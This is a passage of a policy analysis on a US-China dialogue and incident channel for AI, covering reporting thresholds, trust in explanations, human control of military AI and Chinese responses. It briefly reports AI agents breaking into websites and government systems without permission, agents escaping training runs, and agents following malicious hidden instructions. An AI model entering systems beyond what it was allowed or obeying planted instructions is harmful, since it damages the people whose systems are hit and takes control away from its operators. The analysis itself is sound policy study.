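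On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
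| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence". His use of the term does not mean that the two countries have agreed on how to handle superintelligence in the usual sense. Neither text defined an incident or specified what each side had to tell the other, and the Greek site InfoCom (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel.

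Progress afterwards was slow. The foreign ministry said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked about the date of the talks, and Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

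When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the channel's scope and operation were still unclear. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare breach would qualify under Triolo's standard but not under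 Chan's. The United States has no national reporting requirement of the kind Triolo describes, so its government might learn of an accident no sooner than China did.

The other country would also have to believe the explanation. Suppose Beijing discovers that American AI has broken into one of its ministries, and initially puts the chance of an accident at 30%. If Washington would call to explain 80% of real accidents, and would give the same explanation for 20% of deliberate attacks, a call should raise Beijing's estimate to about 63%. If Washington would give that explanation for half of its deliberate attacks, the estimate should rise only to 41%. Each false excuse makes the channel less useful for the next real accident. The call would also come too late if the company took weeks to notice what its agent had done, as happened in the Medicare breach.

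### Earlier understandings

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. There was no second round while Joe Biden was president, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi may have extended this in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

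Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it concerns deliberate military decisions, so it would do nothing about an agent that escaped from a company's training run. The incident channel is more relevant to that danger. Neither promise includes inspections, and it is hard to see how one army could check that a human had made the decision in another.

Existing hotlines have also failed when relations were bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If an AI accident happened while the two governments were suspicious of each other, a call about it might easily be declined too.

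### If China were ahead

American reactions to Chinese accidents give some idea of how Washington would respond if China led in AI and was careless. In May 2021 part of a Chinese rocket fell out of control into the Indian Ocean, hurting no one. The head of NASA, Bill Nelson, said that China was failing to meet responsible standards for space debris, which was an accusation of carelessness rather than hostile intent.

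The American response to Covid-19, by contrast, hardened within months. In April 2020 Trump said that there was a big difference between a mistake that got out of control and something deliberate, and that there should be consequences if China was "knowingly responsible". In September he told the United Nations that the world must hold China accountable for having "unleashed" the virus. Scientists had not settled where it came from, and still have not, but American deaths had risen from about 40,000 to 200,000 since April, and an election was near. China's early secrecy gave him a separate reason for anger. The episode suggests that a government can distinguish a rival's mistake from an attack in principle, but can find the distinction harder to maintain as the damage grows.

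The US government already describes faults in Chinese AI in terms of rivalry. In September 2025 a government testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Careful engineers would want to fix this weakness, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as a comparison of American and "adversary AI".

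Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The distillation charge was also one of "malicious" activity. Both complaints concern deliberate acts, so they show how much Washington distrusts China but not how it would interpret an accident. But Bessent's talks about uncontrolled agents show that the administration can also treat accidents as a shared problem.

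If China took the lead, Bessent's reasoning would support an American effort to catch up, and probably tighter chip controls. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close pursuer makes the leader less careful. Inspections would do more to curb a laboratory's carelessness, but the two countries would have to trust each other enough for Washington to want them and China to allow them. An American president who saw Chinese carelessness as part of a plan might consider sabotage instead.

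### The five questions

Chinese officials saw some danger, since they repeatedly asked for AI to stay under human control and negotiated over uncontrolled agents, but it is less clear how urgent they thought it was. ChinaTalk cites Chan's argument that China will not act seriously until AI safety becomes a priority at home, much as happened with its climate policy. Chinese cybersecurity specialists were already recommending automatic cut-offs and tighter limits on what agents could do, but these measures would protect China from its own agents as much as from American ones.

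China's response differed from that of America's allies. The September signatories asked American companies to accept testing, while China complained about closed circles and chips. Both wanted to be told about serious incidents. That demand is the best sign that China was worried about accidents themselves, because its other complaints would make sense even if American AI never went wrong.

China's responses included building a domestic chip industry, which is a form of internal balancing, and seeking partners in BRICS. But China had been working towards technological independence for years before the first breach by an OpenAI agent, so the breaches cannot explain that effort. They may help explain the incident channel, which fits Wallander and Keohane's idea of managing a risk together. Walt's theory explains the chip industry well but explains little about the channel.

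China's official statements did not accuse the American government of recklessness, but this is only weak evidence that Beijing thought American AI development was safe. Such an accusation might have damaged the summits and endangered the trade truce. China risked little by complaining about American power, which it did every month.

The United States agreed to the channel and the dialogue, perhaps partly because China was willing to talk, though the Hugging Face attack had given Washington its own reason to agree. It did not soften its opposition to global rules, and it tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.
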